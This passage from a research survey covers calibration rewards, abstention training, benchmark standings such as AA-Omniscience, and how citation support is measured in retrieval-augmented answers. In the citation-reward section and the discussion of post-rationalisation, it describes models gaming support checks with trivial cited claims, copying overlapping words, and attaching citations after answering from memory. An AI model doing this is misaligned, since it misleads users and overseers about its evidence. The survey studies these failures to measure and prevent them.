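Ma and colleagues argue that the method inherently produces overconfidence. They state that, unless the reward also encourages variety, any optimal model puts all its probability on a single correct response. Their proof supports a weaker claim, because a model that spreads its probability over several correct responses gets the same reward. But the reward does not discourage putting all the probability on one response, and a model that has become this certain on its training questions may stay certain on new questions that it gets wrong.

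### A reward for honest confidence

Damani and colleagues change the reward so that the stated confidence matters. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), subtracts a Brier penalty from the reward for correctness. If $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the model states confidence $q$, it earns

$$R = y - (q-y)^2$$

Suppose the answer has a true probability $p$ of being correct. The model then earns $1-(1-q)^2$ with probability $p$ and $-q^2$ with probability $1-p$, so the expected reward is

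$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p\bigl(1-(1-q)^2\bigr) - (1-p)q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero when $q = p$ and negative otherwise, so the best policy is to report the true probability, which earns $p^2$. At $p = 0.7$, reporting 0.7 earns 0.49, claiming certainty earns $0.49 - 0.3^2 = 0.40$, and claiming 50% earns 0.45.

Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct. A reward consisting only of the Brier penalty lacks this property. An honest model would earn $-p(1-p)$, which is $-0.21$ at $p = 0.7$, but it could earn 0, the maximum, by giving an absurd answer and stating 0% confidence. Adding 1 point for correctness removes this incentive with the Brier penalty but not with the logarithmic one. Under the logarithmic penalty, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being correct earns $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$, still less than the 0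 earned by a deliberate error stated with 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues prove that a scoring rule works with a fixed bonus for correctness only if its penalties are suitably bounded.

In the experiments, the model reasons, answers, analyzes what could be wrong, and then states its confidence. For training, the researchers removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the HotpotQA questions, so that the model would often lack the evidence it needed. The table gives results for HotpotQA and averages over six other datasets. The classifier is a second model of the same size that judges the first model's answers.

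| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Other accuracy | Other ECE | Other AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR almost eliminated the expected calibration error (ECE) on the task it was trained on and lowered accuracy by about one point. Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward rather than the uncertainty analysis. Prompting the model trained only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model without the analysis had an ECE of 0.09, and its responses were less than half as long as those with it.

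The model's ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar tasks is still large. Its confidences on these tasks were also inconsistent, often adding up to more than 100% when it gave several answers to a question with only one correct answer.

### Separating confidence from accuracy

The derivation describes the best policy under the RLCR reward, but training may not reach that policy. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR on mathematics and found that the model lost accuracy on the hardest problems. Their method, DCPO, uses separate rewards for the answer and the confidence. The table gives accuracy and then ECE for models that stated their confidence.

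| Benchmark | Correctness only | RLCR | DCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 88.0%, 0.105 | 90.2%, 0.051 | 90.2%, 0.049 |
| AIME 2024 | 40.0%, 0.515 | 32.8%, 0.224 | 41.6%, 0.188 |
| AIME 2025 | 28.3%, 0.593 | 24.1%, 0.134 | 28.3%, 0.130 |
| Average of five | 57.4%, 0.372 | 56.5%, 0.139 | 60.8%, 0.128 |

On average, RLCR's accuracy was only 0.9 points lower than that of the model trained on correctness alone. The gap was larger on the two AIME sets, while RLCR scored higher on the three easier benchmarks. Each AIME has just 30 problems, so a difference of seven points is about two problems. But RLCR also did worse on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, scoring 26.7% against 32.0%. The size of the average gap also depends on whether the correctness-only model has to state a confidence. When it didn't, its average accuracy was 60.4%.

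Ma and colleagues attribute the loss to a conflict between the two goals. If an overconfident model's confident responses are more often right than its others, training can lower its average confidence by making those responses rarer, which also makes right answers rarer. The reward formula suggests another possible cause. At a stated confidence of $q$, a right answer earns $2q$ more than a wrong one, so on a hard problem with $q = 0.3$, being right is worth 0.6 instead of the usual 1. However, many training algorithms rescale the rewards within each question, which would cancel much of this effect.

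DCPO applies the correctness reward only to the reasoning and answer tokens, and the calibration reward only to the confidence tokens. The confidence target is a weighted average of the response's own correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the share of the model's responses to the same question that are right. If six of eight responses are right and the weights are equal, the target is 0.875 for a right response and 0.375 for a wrong one.

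DCPO's proof that confidence will match accuracy assumes a proper scoring rule, but its reward penalises the absolute distance from the target, which isn't one. If the only target were whether the answer is right, a model that is right 70% of the time would do best by claiming 100% confidence. Including the group's accuracy reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The evidence for DCPO is therefore empirical, and it shows a clearer advantage over RLCR in accuracy than in calibration.

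The separation is also incomplete, because both rewards still change the same weights, as *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) points out. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the Brier reward and extends it to the confidence a model states during its reasoning as well as after the answer.

### Teaching a model to state what a probe reads

Xi and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. They first trained a probe on the hidden state just before the answer, using only TriviaQA questions. On SimpleQA-Verified, the probe's ECE for Qwen3-14B was 0.075, compared with 0.661 for the model's stated confidence. They then had the model write 20 responses to each training question and replaced the stated confidence in each response with the probe's score. A second model selected the responses whose wording fitted the new score, and the researchers fine-tuned the base version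 of Qwen3-14B on them so that it could state its confidence without the probe.

This reduced the ECE from 0.178 to 0.024 on TriviaQA and from 0.542 to 0.113 on three other sets of factual questions. Labelling each response with the share of the model's answers that were right produced a less well calibrated model, although this share estimates accuracy better than the probe does. The researchers suggest that the model can learn to report what its hidden state already encodes but can only memorise the rest.

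Stating 7% for every SimpleQA-Verified answer would also give an ECE near zero, so the ranking matters too. The probe ranked answers well across questions, but when Qwen3-14B gave both right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe ranked a right one above a wrong one only 65% of the time. In one training example, the model names York as the first British city to be a European City of Culture, with 85% confidence. The correct answer is Glasgow. The probe's score lowers the confidence to 66%, which is still too high.

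### Training a model to abstain

Abstention training teaches a model to decide when not to answer, instead of stating its confidence and leaving the decision to the user. Early methods such as R-Tuning test a model on a set of questions, relabel those it can't answer with "I don't know", and fine-tune it on the result. These labels go out of date as soon as the model changes. Reinforcement learning avoids this by scoring the current model's outputs. TruthRL, a widely used version, gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and $-1$ for an error.

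Under this scoring, a model should abstain when its chance of being right is below 50%. *TIAR* (2026) criticises this threshold because it doesn't account for how difficult the training questions are. It makes the reward for abstaining depend on $\hat p$, the share of attempts that succeed. The reward falls from 1 when none succeed to 0 when half do and $-1$ when all do. This widens the reward gap between good and bad decisions, but attempting and abstaining still earn the same at 50%, so the threshold doesn't change.

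Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, ask whether abstention training is better than setting a threshold on an ordinary confidence score. The usual measures can't settle this because models abstain at different rates. A model that answers 5% of questions will make few errors however poorly it chooses them. The researchers therefore compare methods at equal coverage $c$, and split the error rate among the answers given, or risk, into parts:

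$$\mathrm{risk} = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{\mathrm{ans}} - \frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\mathrm{dis}}$$

Here $r_0$ is the error rate of the original model when it answers everything. $G_{\mathrm{ans}}$ is the net number of errors that training turned into right answers, divided by the number of questions answered. $G_{\mathrm{dis}}$ is the share of abstentions that fall on questions the original model would have got wrong.

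Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. A method then makes it abstain on 30 of them, including 24 it would have got wrong. That leaves 16 errors among 70 answers, a risk of 23%, and six needless refusals. If training also corrects four of the remaining errors, the risk falls to 17%, even though the model is no better at choosing when to abstain.

TruthRL had lower risk than semantic entropy with a threshold because it also learned to answer more questions correctly. Across three models and three sets of factual questions, 84.3% of TruthRL's abstentions were on questions that the starting model had got wrong, compared with 84.6% for semantic entropy and 59.5% for plain log-probability. With either TruthRL or semantic entropy, about one abstention in six withheld an answer that would have been right.

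Zhang and colleagues then trained models for accuracy alone and fitted a probe to decide which answers to withhold. At equal coverage, the average risk was 1.5 percentage points lower than with TruthRL and 8.1 points lower than with R-Tuning. The result against TruthRL was fairly close, as the probe method won 17 of 27 comparisons. A stronger reason to prefer the simpler method is that developers can change its threshold at any time, whereas TruthRL's answer rate barely changed even when the researchers retrained it with a different reward for abstaining. But a probe requires access to hidden states, so customers of most commercial models can't add one themselves.

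Two other projects address the side effects of abstention training. *Abstain-R1* (2026) uses roughly equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions in its first training stage, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything or answer everything. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) varies the confidence threshold given in the prompt during training. In a control condition, the prompts vary but the reward stays the same. Comparing the two conditions can distinguish a model that has learned to follow the threshold from one that has only seen many thresholds.

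### Questions that have no answer

Abstention training mostly concerns facts that a model doesn't know. But many questions have no definite answer, because they leave out information or rest on a false premise. If a vet prescribes a dose per kilogram, nobody can say how much to give a dog without knowing its weight. Kirichenko and colleagues collected over 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, along with answerable ones. They sorted the unanswerable ones into six situations: unknown answers, false premises, outdated information, subjective questions, missing context and unclear intent. They made three of the datasets by deleting everything before the final question in existing mathematics and science problems.

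The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. Pointing out the missing information counts as abstaining. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to nearly zero on a medical dataset with missing context. Increasing Llama 3.1 from 8 to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference. When the models abstained, they were usually right to, so needless refusals were not the main problem. A language model judged whether each response was an abstention and agreed with human annotators 88% of the time.

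Reasoning training made models worse at abstaining. DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1 abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. They also abstained less in mathematics and science, the fields their developers had specifically trained them for. When a question lacked necessary context, the reasoning models often invented it. They sometimes expressed doubt while reasoning but still gave a definite final answer. Letting them reason for longer generally raised accuracy but reduced abstention further. A carefully written system prompt helped, although the researchers doubt that it addresses the cause.

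The reward used in training may be what reduces abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, a series of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of post-training, and found that abstention fell after the stage that rewards verifiably correct answers. If every training question has an answer, a model never receives a reward for declining to give one. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) adds that reasoning models represent internally that a problem has no solution but fail to act on that information.

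These results come from models such as GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer generations have replaced. Recent results show that some newer reasoning models readily abstain from factual questions when they lack the answer. This is weaker evidence of how they handle questions with false premises or missing context, because a model must first detect the problem.

### Current standings on AA-Omniscience

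The most up-to-date comparison of commercial models comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI systems. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its benchmark of 6,000 difficult factual questions in areas such as law, health and software. Models have no access to search, and the prompt tells them that abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer. With $c$ correct, $p$ partly correct and $i$ incorrect answers and $a$ abstentions, the two main measures are

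$$\text{index} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

A model with 40 correct answers, 5 partly correct, 30 incorrect and 25 abstentions has an index of 10 and a hallucination rate of 50%. The hallucination rate is the share of incorrect answers among the questions the model didn't get fully right, here 30 out of 60. The share of all its answers that are incorrect is lower, at 30 out of 75, or 40%, because abstentions don't count as answers.

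When the benchmark launched in November 2025, only three of 36 models had an index above zero, and Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. GPT-6 Astra led the September 2026 standings on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page with 44, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 43. The company has since removed questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), the October version, ranks Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Scores from the two versions aren't comparable.

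A higher index doesn't necessarily mean that a model is better at recognising what it doesn't know. The table breaks down some of the results. The share of wrong answers was calculated from the other published figures, as were both hallucination rates for Fable 5.1, Carbon's accuracy and GPT-5's index.

| Version | Model | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 |
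| November 2025 | Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 48% | 5 |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 73% | 43 |
| October 2026 (v1.1) | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 69% | 46 |
| October 2026 (v1.1) | Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 11% | 54 |

Fable 5.1 did far better in September than Claude 4.1 Opus did at launch because it knew many more of the answers. But when it didn't have the right answer, it was more likely to give a wrong one. Carbon gets fewer questions right than Fable 5.1 but gives less than a quarter as many wrong answers.

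MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate in September, at 1%. The rate excludes correct answers, so a model can reach 0% by never answering. A model this small can know few of the answers to questions written for experts, so it must have declined nearly all the rest or, at most, given partly correct answers. Jackson and colleagues also foresaw this weakness in the index, where a model that always abstained would score zero, which would have put it fourth at launch. In the October version, a large model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest rate, at 4%.

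The index's rankings also depend on how heavily it penalizes errors. It deducts one point for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%. Without this penalty, Fable 5.1 would have ranked above Carbon in October. With a penalty of nine points, which suits a user who wants at least 90% certainty, Carbon would score about 17 and Fable 5.1 about −130, far below a model that never answers. Both models might abstain more if the prompt stated the higher penalty, as the models in the SimpleQA experiment did.

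## Grounding answers in retrieved documents

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection of documents, or the web, and adds the passages it finds to the prompt before the model answers. The passages can supply facts when the model would otherwise have to say "I don't know", and citations let the reader check them. Each stage can introduce an error that the reader can't see from the finished answer alone.

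### From a question to a cited answer

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a question that takes more than one search to answer, which is where Yoko Ono's spouse was born. The intended spouse is John Lennon, who was born in Liverpool. After the decision to search, a system goes through up to six stages.

1. The system turns the question into search queries. It has to identify the spouse before it can look up a birthplace. A badly formed query might find Ono's own birthplace, Tokyo.
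2. A retriever ranks passages by shared words, by the similarity of their embeddings, or by both. The system that Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) tested in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* uses a keyword search to pick 30 Wikipedia passages of about 100 tokens, and a second model then chooses the best five. The right passage may be missing and a similar one present, such as a passage about Ono's first husband, Toshi Ichiyanagi.
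3. The system judges whether the passages contain enough information. It may wrongly accept a passage about Lennon's childhood in Liverpool, which doesn't establish that he was born there.
4. The model writes the answer. It may misread a passage or add something from memory, such as a wrong birth year.
5. The model, or another program, attaches citations. It may cite a passage that mentions Lennon but not his birthplace, or leave the main claim without a citation.
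6. A checker compares each claim with the cited passage. It may accept an unsupported claim or reject a supported one.

Some systems leave out the third or the sixth stage. Errors carry over from one stage to the next. If the retriever misses a passage, the model may invent the fact it needed, so you can't tell from a wrong answer which stage to repair.

### When the passages do not contain the answer

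In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) separate failures of retrieval from failures of the model. They call a context sufficient if it contains enough information for a plausible and definitive answer to the question. The answer doesn't have to be true, so a system can apply this test without knowing the right answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one example, agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 question-context pairs, with a margin of error of about five percentage points because the sample is small.

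The researchers used this rater to sort the questions in three datasets. Musique's questions require combining two to four facts, and 55.4% of its contexts were insufficient, even though the passages came with the dataset. Well-known benchmarks can therefore penalise a model for failing to find an answer that isn't in its documents.

The models abstained less often when given retrieved passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% without passages to 52% with them, GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%. Some of this fall is desirable, because the passages let the models answer more questions correctly. But when the context was insufficient, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Joren and colleagues suggest that any added context may make a model more confident, whether or not it helps. Even with sufficient context, wrong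 answers usually outnumbered abstentions, so a better search engine would remove only some of the errors.

The models correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient context, so a system that always abstained on them would lose many right answers. Sometimes a model had learned the answer in training, or a passage supplied the one fact it was missing. A model could also guess right on a yes-or-no question, and the rater sometimes labelled a sufficient context as insufficient. An accuracy test counts all these answers as correct, but citing the passages would mislead the reader when they don't establish the claim.

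Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's confidence in a logistic regression, and had the model abstain when the score was low. Among the questions the models answered, the share of correct answers rose by between 2% and 10%. For Gemma 27B on Musique, adding the sufficiency label gave no improvement over using the model's confidence alone.

The newer models that have replaced all of these still give wrong answers when they can search. Cheng and colleagues gave 15 models the same search engine and 1,884 questions chosen to be hard to answer without one. Gemini 3 Pro declined 4.4% of the questions and answered 11.8% wrongly. Claude 4.5 Opus declined 16.9% and answered 9.9% wrongly, while GPT-5.1 declined 13.0% and answered 24.6% wrongly. The test doesn't record whether the search results were sufficient, so these errors could come from poor queries, poor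 results or poor use of good results.

### Measuring support

To measure support, an evaluator splits the answer into claims and tests each one against the passage it cites. The test can use an entailment model or a language model prompted to act as a judge. Two numbers then summarise the results:

$$\text{citation precision} = \frac{\text{citations that support their claim}}{\text{all citations}}, \qquad \text{citation recall} = \frac{\text{claims with a supporting citation}}{\text{all claims}}$$

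Suppose a model answers a question about a footbridge with four claims.

| Claim | Citation | What the cited passage contains | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1998 | 1 | The opening date | Yes |
| It cost £4 million | 2 | The cost | Yes |
| It replaced a ferry | 2 | A ferry, but not why it closed | No |
| It carries 3,000 people a day | None | – | No |

Two of the three citations support their claims, so precision is 67%. Two of the four claims have support, so recall is 50%. Neither number depends on whether the claims are true.

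Splitting an answer into claims can be difficult. In one example from Wallat and colleagues, the citation follows the single word "tallest", so the evaluator has to reconstruct the full claim, that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world, before testing it. In another, a user asks how long a character in the novel *The Choice* was in a coma. The answer has five citations for the book's title and its being a novel, but none for "three months", the only part the user asked about. Such an answer could have perfect citation precision, and an average over many answers would give its trivial citations as much weight as useful ones. Some claims are also supported only by two passages together, so testing each passage separately would wrongly reject both.

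A system can also use an evaluator's support score for each claim to remove doubtful ones, as some conformal methods do. An evaluator can score the intermediate steps of a chain of thought in the same way.

### Whether support measures transfer between datasets

Researchers often treat automatic measures of whether cited evidence supports a sentence as interchangeable. In *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026) tested eight of these measures against human judgements. Their main test used 1,610 examples from the four datasets in AttributionBench, and they added 2,150 from an independent dataset, HAGRID. The table gives AUROC for four of the measures. BERTScore compares the embeddings of the words in two texts. The entailment model was trained on MNLI, a general collection of sentence pairs, and MiniCheck is a model built to check claims against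 documents.

| Dataset | Word overlap | BERTScore | Entailment model | MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA | 0.634 | 0.692 | 0.904 | 0.884 |
| LFQA | 0.802 | 0.909 | 0.531 | 0.852 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 0.818 | 0.838 | 0.822 | 0.783 |
| ExpertQA | 0.539 | 0.569 | 0.565 | 0.577 |
| HAGRID | 0.752 | 0.793 | 0.800 | 0.791 |

The entailment model was the best of the eight measures on AttributedQA, which has short claims, but barely better than chance on LFQA, which has long answers. BERTScore did badly on AttributedQA but was the best measure on LFQA. An evaluator who chose the best measure on AttributedQA and then used it on LFQA would have learned almost nothing about whether the documents supported the answers.

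Long answers don't fully explain the near-chance result on LFQA, because HAGRID's answers are also long and the same entailment model did best there. HAGRID's evidence is short quotations, whereas LFQA's passages are about 320 words long, so long evidence may be part of the problem. Doubling the number of tokens the model could read made no difference. A different entailment model, trained on fact-checking data, scored 0.720 on LFQA, so the near-chance result is specific to the first model and doesn't apply to entailment in general.

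Averaging over several datasets doesn't produce a safe default either. Ding and colleagues repeatedly set aside one of the four AttributionBench datasets, chose the measure with the best average on the other three, and applied it to the fourth. The chosen measure fell short of the best one by 0.172 AUROC on average. Using MiniCheck throughout would have reduced the shortfall to 0.044, but choosing it required seeing the results on all four datasets. Word overlap is especially weak on short claims with small edits. On VitaminC, a fact-checking dataset, it scored 0.619, compared with 0.811 for the general entailment model. This is unsurprising, since changing "8%" to "12%" changes a claim's meaning but almost none of its words.

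Claude Opus 4.8, a prompted language model, was steadier than the automatic measures, but it cost about a hundred times as much and returned no usable score for 15% of the examples. Its AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.92 on the four AttributionBench datasets, though other measures did better on some of them.

Agreement between two judges is also weak evidence that they are right. When Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 labelled the same 160 examples, their Cohen's kappa (0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement) was 0.83 with each other but only about 0.47 with people. Some of that gap may come from mistakes in the human labels, particularly on ExpertQA, where every measure did poorly. Ding and colleagues recommend labelling a sample of one's own data by hand before choosing a measure.

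### FACTS and its judges

The best-known test of support in long answers is FACTS Grounding, which Google DeepMind (2024) launched with 1,719 examples. Each example has a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request such as a summary, and an instruction to use only the document. A response passes if the document supports every claim that needs support. This is a strict standard for long responses, since a response with 20 claims passes only 82% of the time even if each claim independently has a 99% chance of being supported.

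A model could pass easily by saying very little. For example, if asked for the advantages and disadvantages of wind energy, it could reply that wind energy is clean but has some challenges, which the document would fully support. The judges therefore also check whether a response addresses the request, and fail it if it doesn't.

In December 2025, Cheng and colleagues replaced the judges and made FACTS Grounding one of four parts of a larger suite. In FACTS Parametric, models answer factual questions without access to documents. In FACTS Search, they can use a search engine, and in FACTS Multimodal, they answer questions about images. The table gives percentages for selected models on the three text-based parts. Most margins of error are about two points.

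| Model | Grounding | Search | Parametric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.9 | 63.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | 60.0 | 30.7 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 77.7 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 83.8 | 76.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 | 73.2 | 30.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 | 62.4 | 43.2 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 74.8 | 57.1 |

Keeping to a document is evidently a different skill from recalling facts or finding them. Gemini 3 Pro scored much higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on factual knowledge and search but lower on Grounding. Three-quarters of o3's answers to the search questions were correct, but barely a third of its long responses passed on Grounding.

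In March 2026, The Aggregate Digest's newsletter *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) listed GPT-5.2 as the leader on Grounding, with 76.2%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as the leader on Search, with 85.6%. The best average it listed for the suite was 67.7%, below the 68.8% that Cheng and colleagues reported for Gemini 3 Pro, so the two sets of scores may not be fully comparable.

The judges make many mistakes, so a Grounding score of 76% doesn't mean that 24% of the responses contain unsupported claims. Cheng and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with human ratings of 320 responses. The paper's published rates imply that people accepted 252 and rejected 68. The table shows how the two current judges, and one judge from the first version with its original prompt, rated the same responses.

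| Judge | Unsupported responses caught, of 68 | Supported responses wrongly rejected, of 252 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 | 42 |
| GPT-5 | 46 | 69 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (first version) | 10 | 3 |

The two current judges catch far more unsupported responses than Gemini 1.5 Pro did, but both agree with people less often than a judge that accepted every response, which would agree 79% of the time. Such a judge would be useless because it would catch no unsupported responses. If the current judges' error rates applied to every model, a model whose responses were all fully supported would score only about 78%, so GPT-5.2's score may be close to the highest these judges can give.

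The judges' error rates probably vary between the models they score. If the rates were the same for every model, one whose responses all contained unsupported claims would score about 42%, and o3 scored lower. Either the judges disqualified many of o3's responses for not addressing the request, or they treated its writing differently from the responses in the human comparison. Models are also known to favour their own output, which is why FACTS uses judges from two companies. The two judges came second and third on Grounding in December, behind a model from the same family as one of them. They may be good at the task, but the scores can't rule out favouritism.

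FACTS tests models under controlled conditions, and its Search part grades the final answer without checking citations. Users of AI search products also need to know how often a link supports the sentence beside it. Ding and colleagues cite a 2023 audit of these products by Liu, Zhang and Liang, which found that fluent answers often cited sources that did not support them. The products have changed a great deal since then, so the audit is better evidence that fluency is a poor guide to support than of how often citations are wrong today.

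### Citations attached after the fact

A model may not have used a cited passage to produce its answer, even if the citation passes every check. Suppose a model can name Berlin as the capital of Germany without retrieval, and the retriever supplies a passage that confirms it. The model may have taken the answer from the passage, or it may have generated the answer from what it learned in training and then found a passage that matched. The answer and the citation are identical in both cases. Wallat and colleagues call the second case post-rationalisation.

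In some systems, a model writes an answer from memory, and a program then searches for passages to support it. In others, the model receives the retrieved passages before it answers, but a separate search supplies the citations. Asking the model to write the citations itself makes faithful citations possible but doesn't guarantee them. The template for Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), has the model predict which documents to cite, write an answer without citations, and then write a version with them.

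Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the document supports the statement and helped influence the model to make it. They propose two tests. If someone changes the relevant fact in the document, the model should change its answer or rely on something else. If someone adds an irrelevant document, the citations should stay the same as long as the answer does.

They ran the second test on Command R+ with questions from Natural Questions. They took short statements that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", and appended them to other documents, where they had no factual context. The model then answered again and repeated the original statement in 63% to 70% of cases. How often it cited the altered document depended on the kind of document:

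| Document with the added words | Cited for the statement |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| A document the model had considered relevant but not cited | 57% |
| A document the model had cited for something else | 55% |

The paper's abstract describes this as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness. That overstates the result, because 57% is how often the model cited a planted document in one condition, not a share of its normal citations. The planted words don't support the statement on their own, so most of these citations would also fail an ordinary check for support. The experiment shows that the model sometimes cites by matching words, but not how often it answers from memory and then adds a correct citation. It tested only one model, from 2024.

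Whether a model took its answer from the cited passage or from memory hardly matters to a reader who opens the passage and finds that it establishes the claim. It matters more in law or medicine, where the passages are long and the reader may not be able to judge them. If a statute has changed, a model that answers from memory will give the old rule and may cite a passage from the new statute that uses the same terms. The citation then makes the wrong answer look supported, and a reader would find the error only by reading the passage carefully.

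### Conflicts between documents and memory

A model's memory and a retrieved document can disagree because either is wrong or out of date. Joren and colleagues describe earlier experiments that created such conflicts by swapping a name in a passage for a wrong one, or by having a language model write a passage supporting a wrong answer.

Tests of grounding usually specify which source the model should follow when a document conflicts with its memory. FACTS Grounding requires the model to use only the document, so a model that repeats a misprint passes and one that corrects it from memory may fail. This rule suits a user who wants a summary of a contract, but when a user asks a factual question, the model has to judge whether the document or its memory is more likely to be right.

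Suppose a document of a certain kind is right with probability $d$, the model's memory is right with probability $m$, and their errors are independent. When the two disagree, the chances that the document is right and that the memory is right are proportional to $d(1-m)$ and $m(1-d)$, so the document is the better choice exactly when $d > m$. If an official register is right 95% of the time and the model's memory 70%, the register is about eight times as likely as the memory to be right when they disagree. If the document is a forum post that is right 60% of the time, the model should keep its own answer.

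The rule requires an accurate estimate of how reliable the model's memory is, which is the problem of calibration again. A model that is right 70% of the time but estimates its memory to be 98% reliable would favor its memory over the register. The rule also fails when the errors aren't independent. If the model learned a false claim from the same website that the search returns, its memory and the document will agree, so there will be no conflict to detect. Ten pages that copy the claim from one another add hardly any evidence, but a system that counts sources would treat them as ten confirmations.

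Measures of support can't detect unreliable sources. As Wallat and colleagues point out, a wrong answer can have a correct citation if the cited document is false. The sufficiency test has the same limit, because it checks only whether the context yields a plausible answer. Joren and colleagues count passages that contradict each other as insufficient, but a single false passage is sufficient by their definition.

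A passage can also mislead without being false. Ding and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues in which distracting passages greatly reduced performance. They also cite earlier work that found closely related distractors to be the most harmful. These are the passages a retriever is most likely to return by mistake.

### Training with citation rewards

Developers can also train models to cite well by rewarding them when the cited sources support their answers, in addition to rewarding correct answers. Ding and colleagues list several such projects. In 2022, Menick and colleagues used human feedback to teach a model to back its answers with verified quotations, and in 2024, Huang and colleagues introduced detailed rewards for citations. GRACE, a 2026 method by Zhao and colleagues, also bases the reward on whether the evidence is sufficient and whether the model abstains from answering.

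A model rewarded for supporting its claims can raise its score without improving its answer. In the footbridge example, precision was 67% and recall 50%. Deleting the two unsupported claims raises both to 100%, but the reader learns less. The model could instead keep all four claims and add six trivial ones with correct citations, such as the fact that the bridge crosses a river. This raises precision to 89% and recall to 80%, even though the two unsupported claims remain.

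Models can also learn to exploit mistakes in the checker, because reinforcement learning favours any wording that earns the reward. If the reward depends on shared words, the model gains by copying phrases from a passage whether or not they support the claim. Ding and colleagues tested how easily word overlap is misled by mixing the passages for each answer with unrelated ones that shared many of the answer's words. Word overlap ranked an unrelated passage first 22.5% of the time, compared with 6.6% for a measure based on embeddings. The experiment tested only whether the measures find the right passage, but a reward with the same weakness would teach a model to cite unrelated passages with similar wording.

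Checking that the response addresses the request, as FACTS does, prevents the emptiest answers. Counting only claims that help answer the question would remove the gain from trivial claims. Neither helps with post-rationalisation, because a reward based on the finished text scores a citation the same whether it informed the answer or the model added it afterwards.

Training could reward actual reliance on a document by altering a fact in it and giving the reward only if the answer changes accordingly. This would turn the first of the two tests by Wallat and colleagues into a training signal. But it would also teach the model to follow false documents, because the altered fact is an error. To avoid this, the training would have to include sources of different quality and reward the model for following a document only when the document is more reliable than the model's memory.

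## Checking the steps of a model's reasoning

Checking only a model's final answer can miss errors in its reasoning. The chain of thought written before the answer gives a checker more to examine. It also raises two separate questions: whether each step is valid and supported, and whether the written steps produced the answer. The first question concerns support and the second faithfulness, though *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) calls them "context faithfulness" and "process faithfulness".

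### How often steps lack support

GRACE (unrelated to the training method of the same name) is a benchmark for checking whether individual reasoning steps are supported. Ten models answered questions from four datasets and cited the supplied text as they reasoned. Two of the datasets require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages, and the other two contain logic questions from exams. The models wrote about 160,000 chains of thought, with more than 640,000 steps in total.

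Pham and colleagues derived their error types from a language model's criticisms instead of choosing them in advance. The model criticised a sample of the steps in its own words and flagged over 30,000 of them. A clustering program sorted most of these criticisms into 138 groups, which the researchers merged into eight types. The table gives an invented example of each.

| Questions | Type of error | Example |
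|---|---|---|
| Facts | Groundedness violation | Gives a birth year that no passage contains |
| Facts | Contradiction | Writes 1975 where the passage has 1957 |
| Facts | Confusion | Gives one sister's birthplace to the other |
| Facts | Evidence neglect | Claims that a date is missing when the passage gives it |
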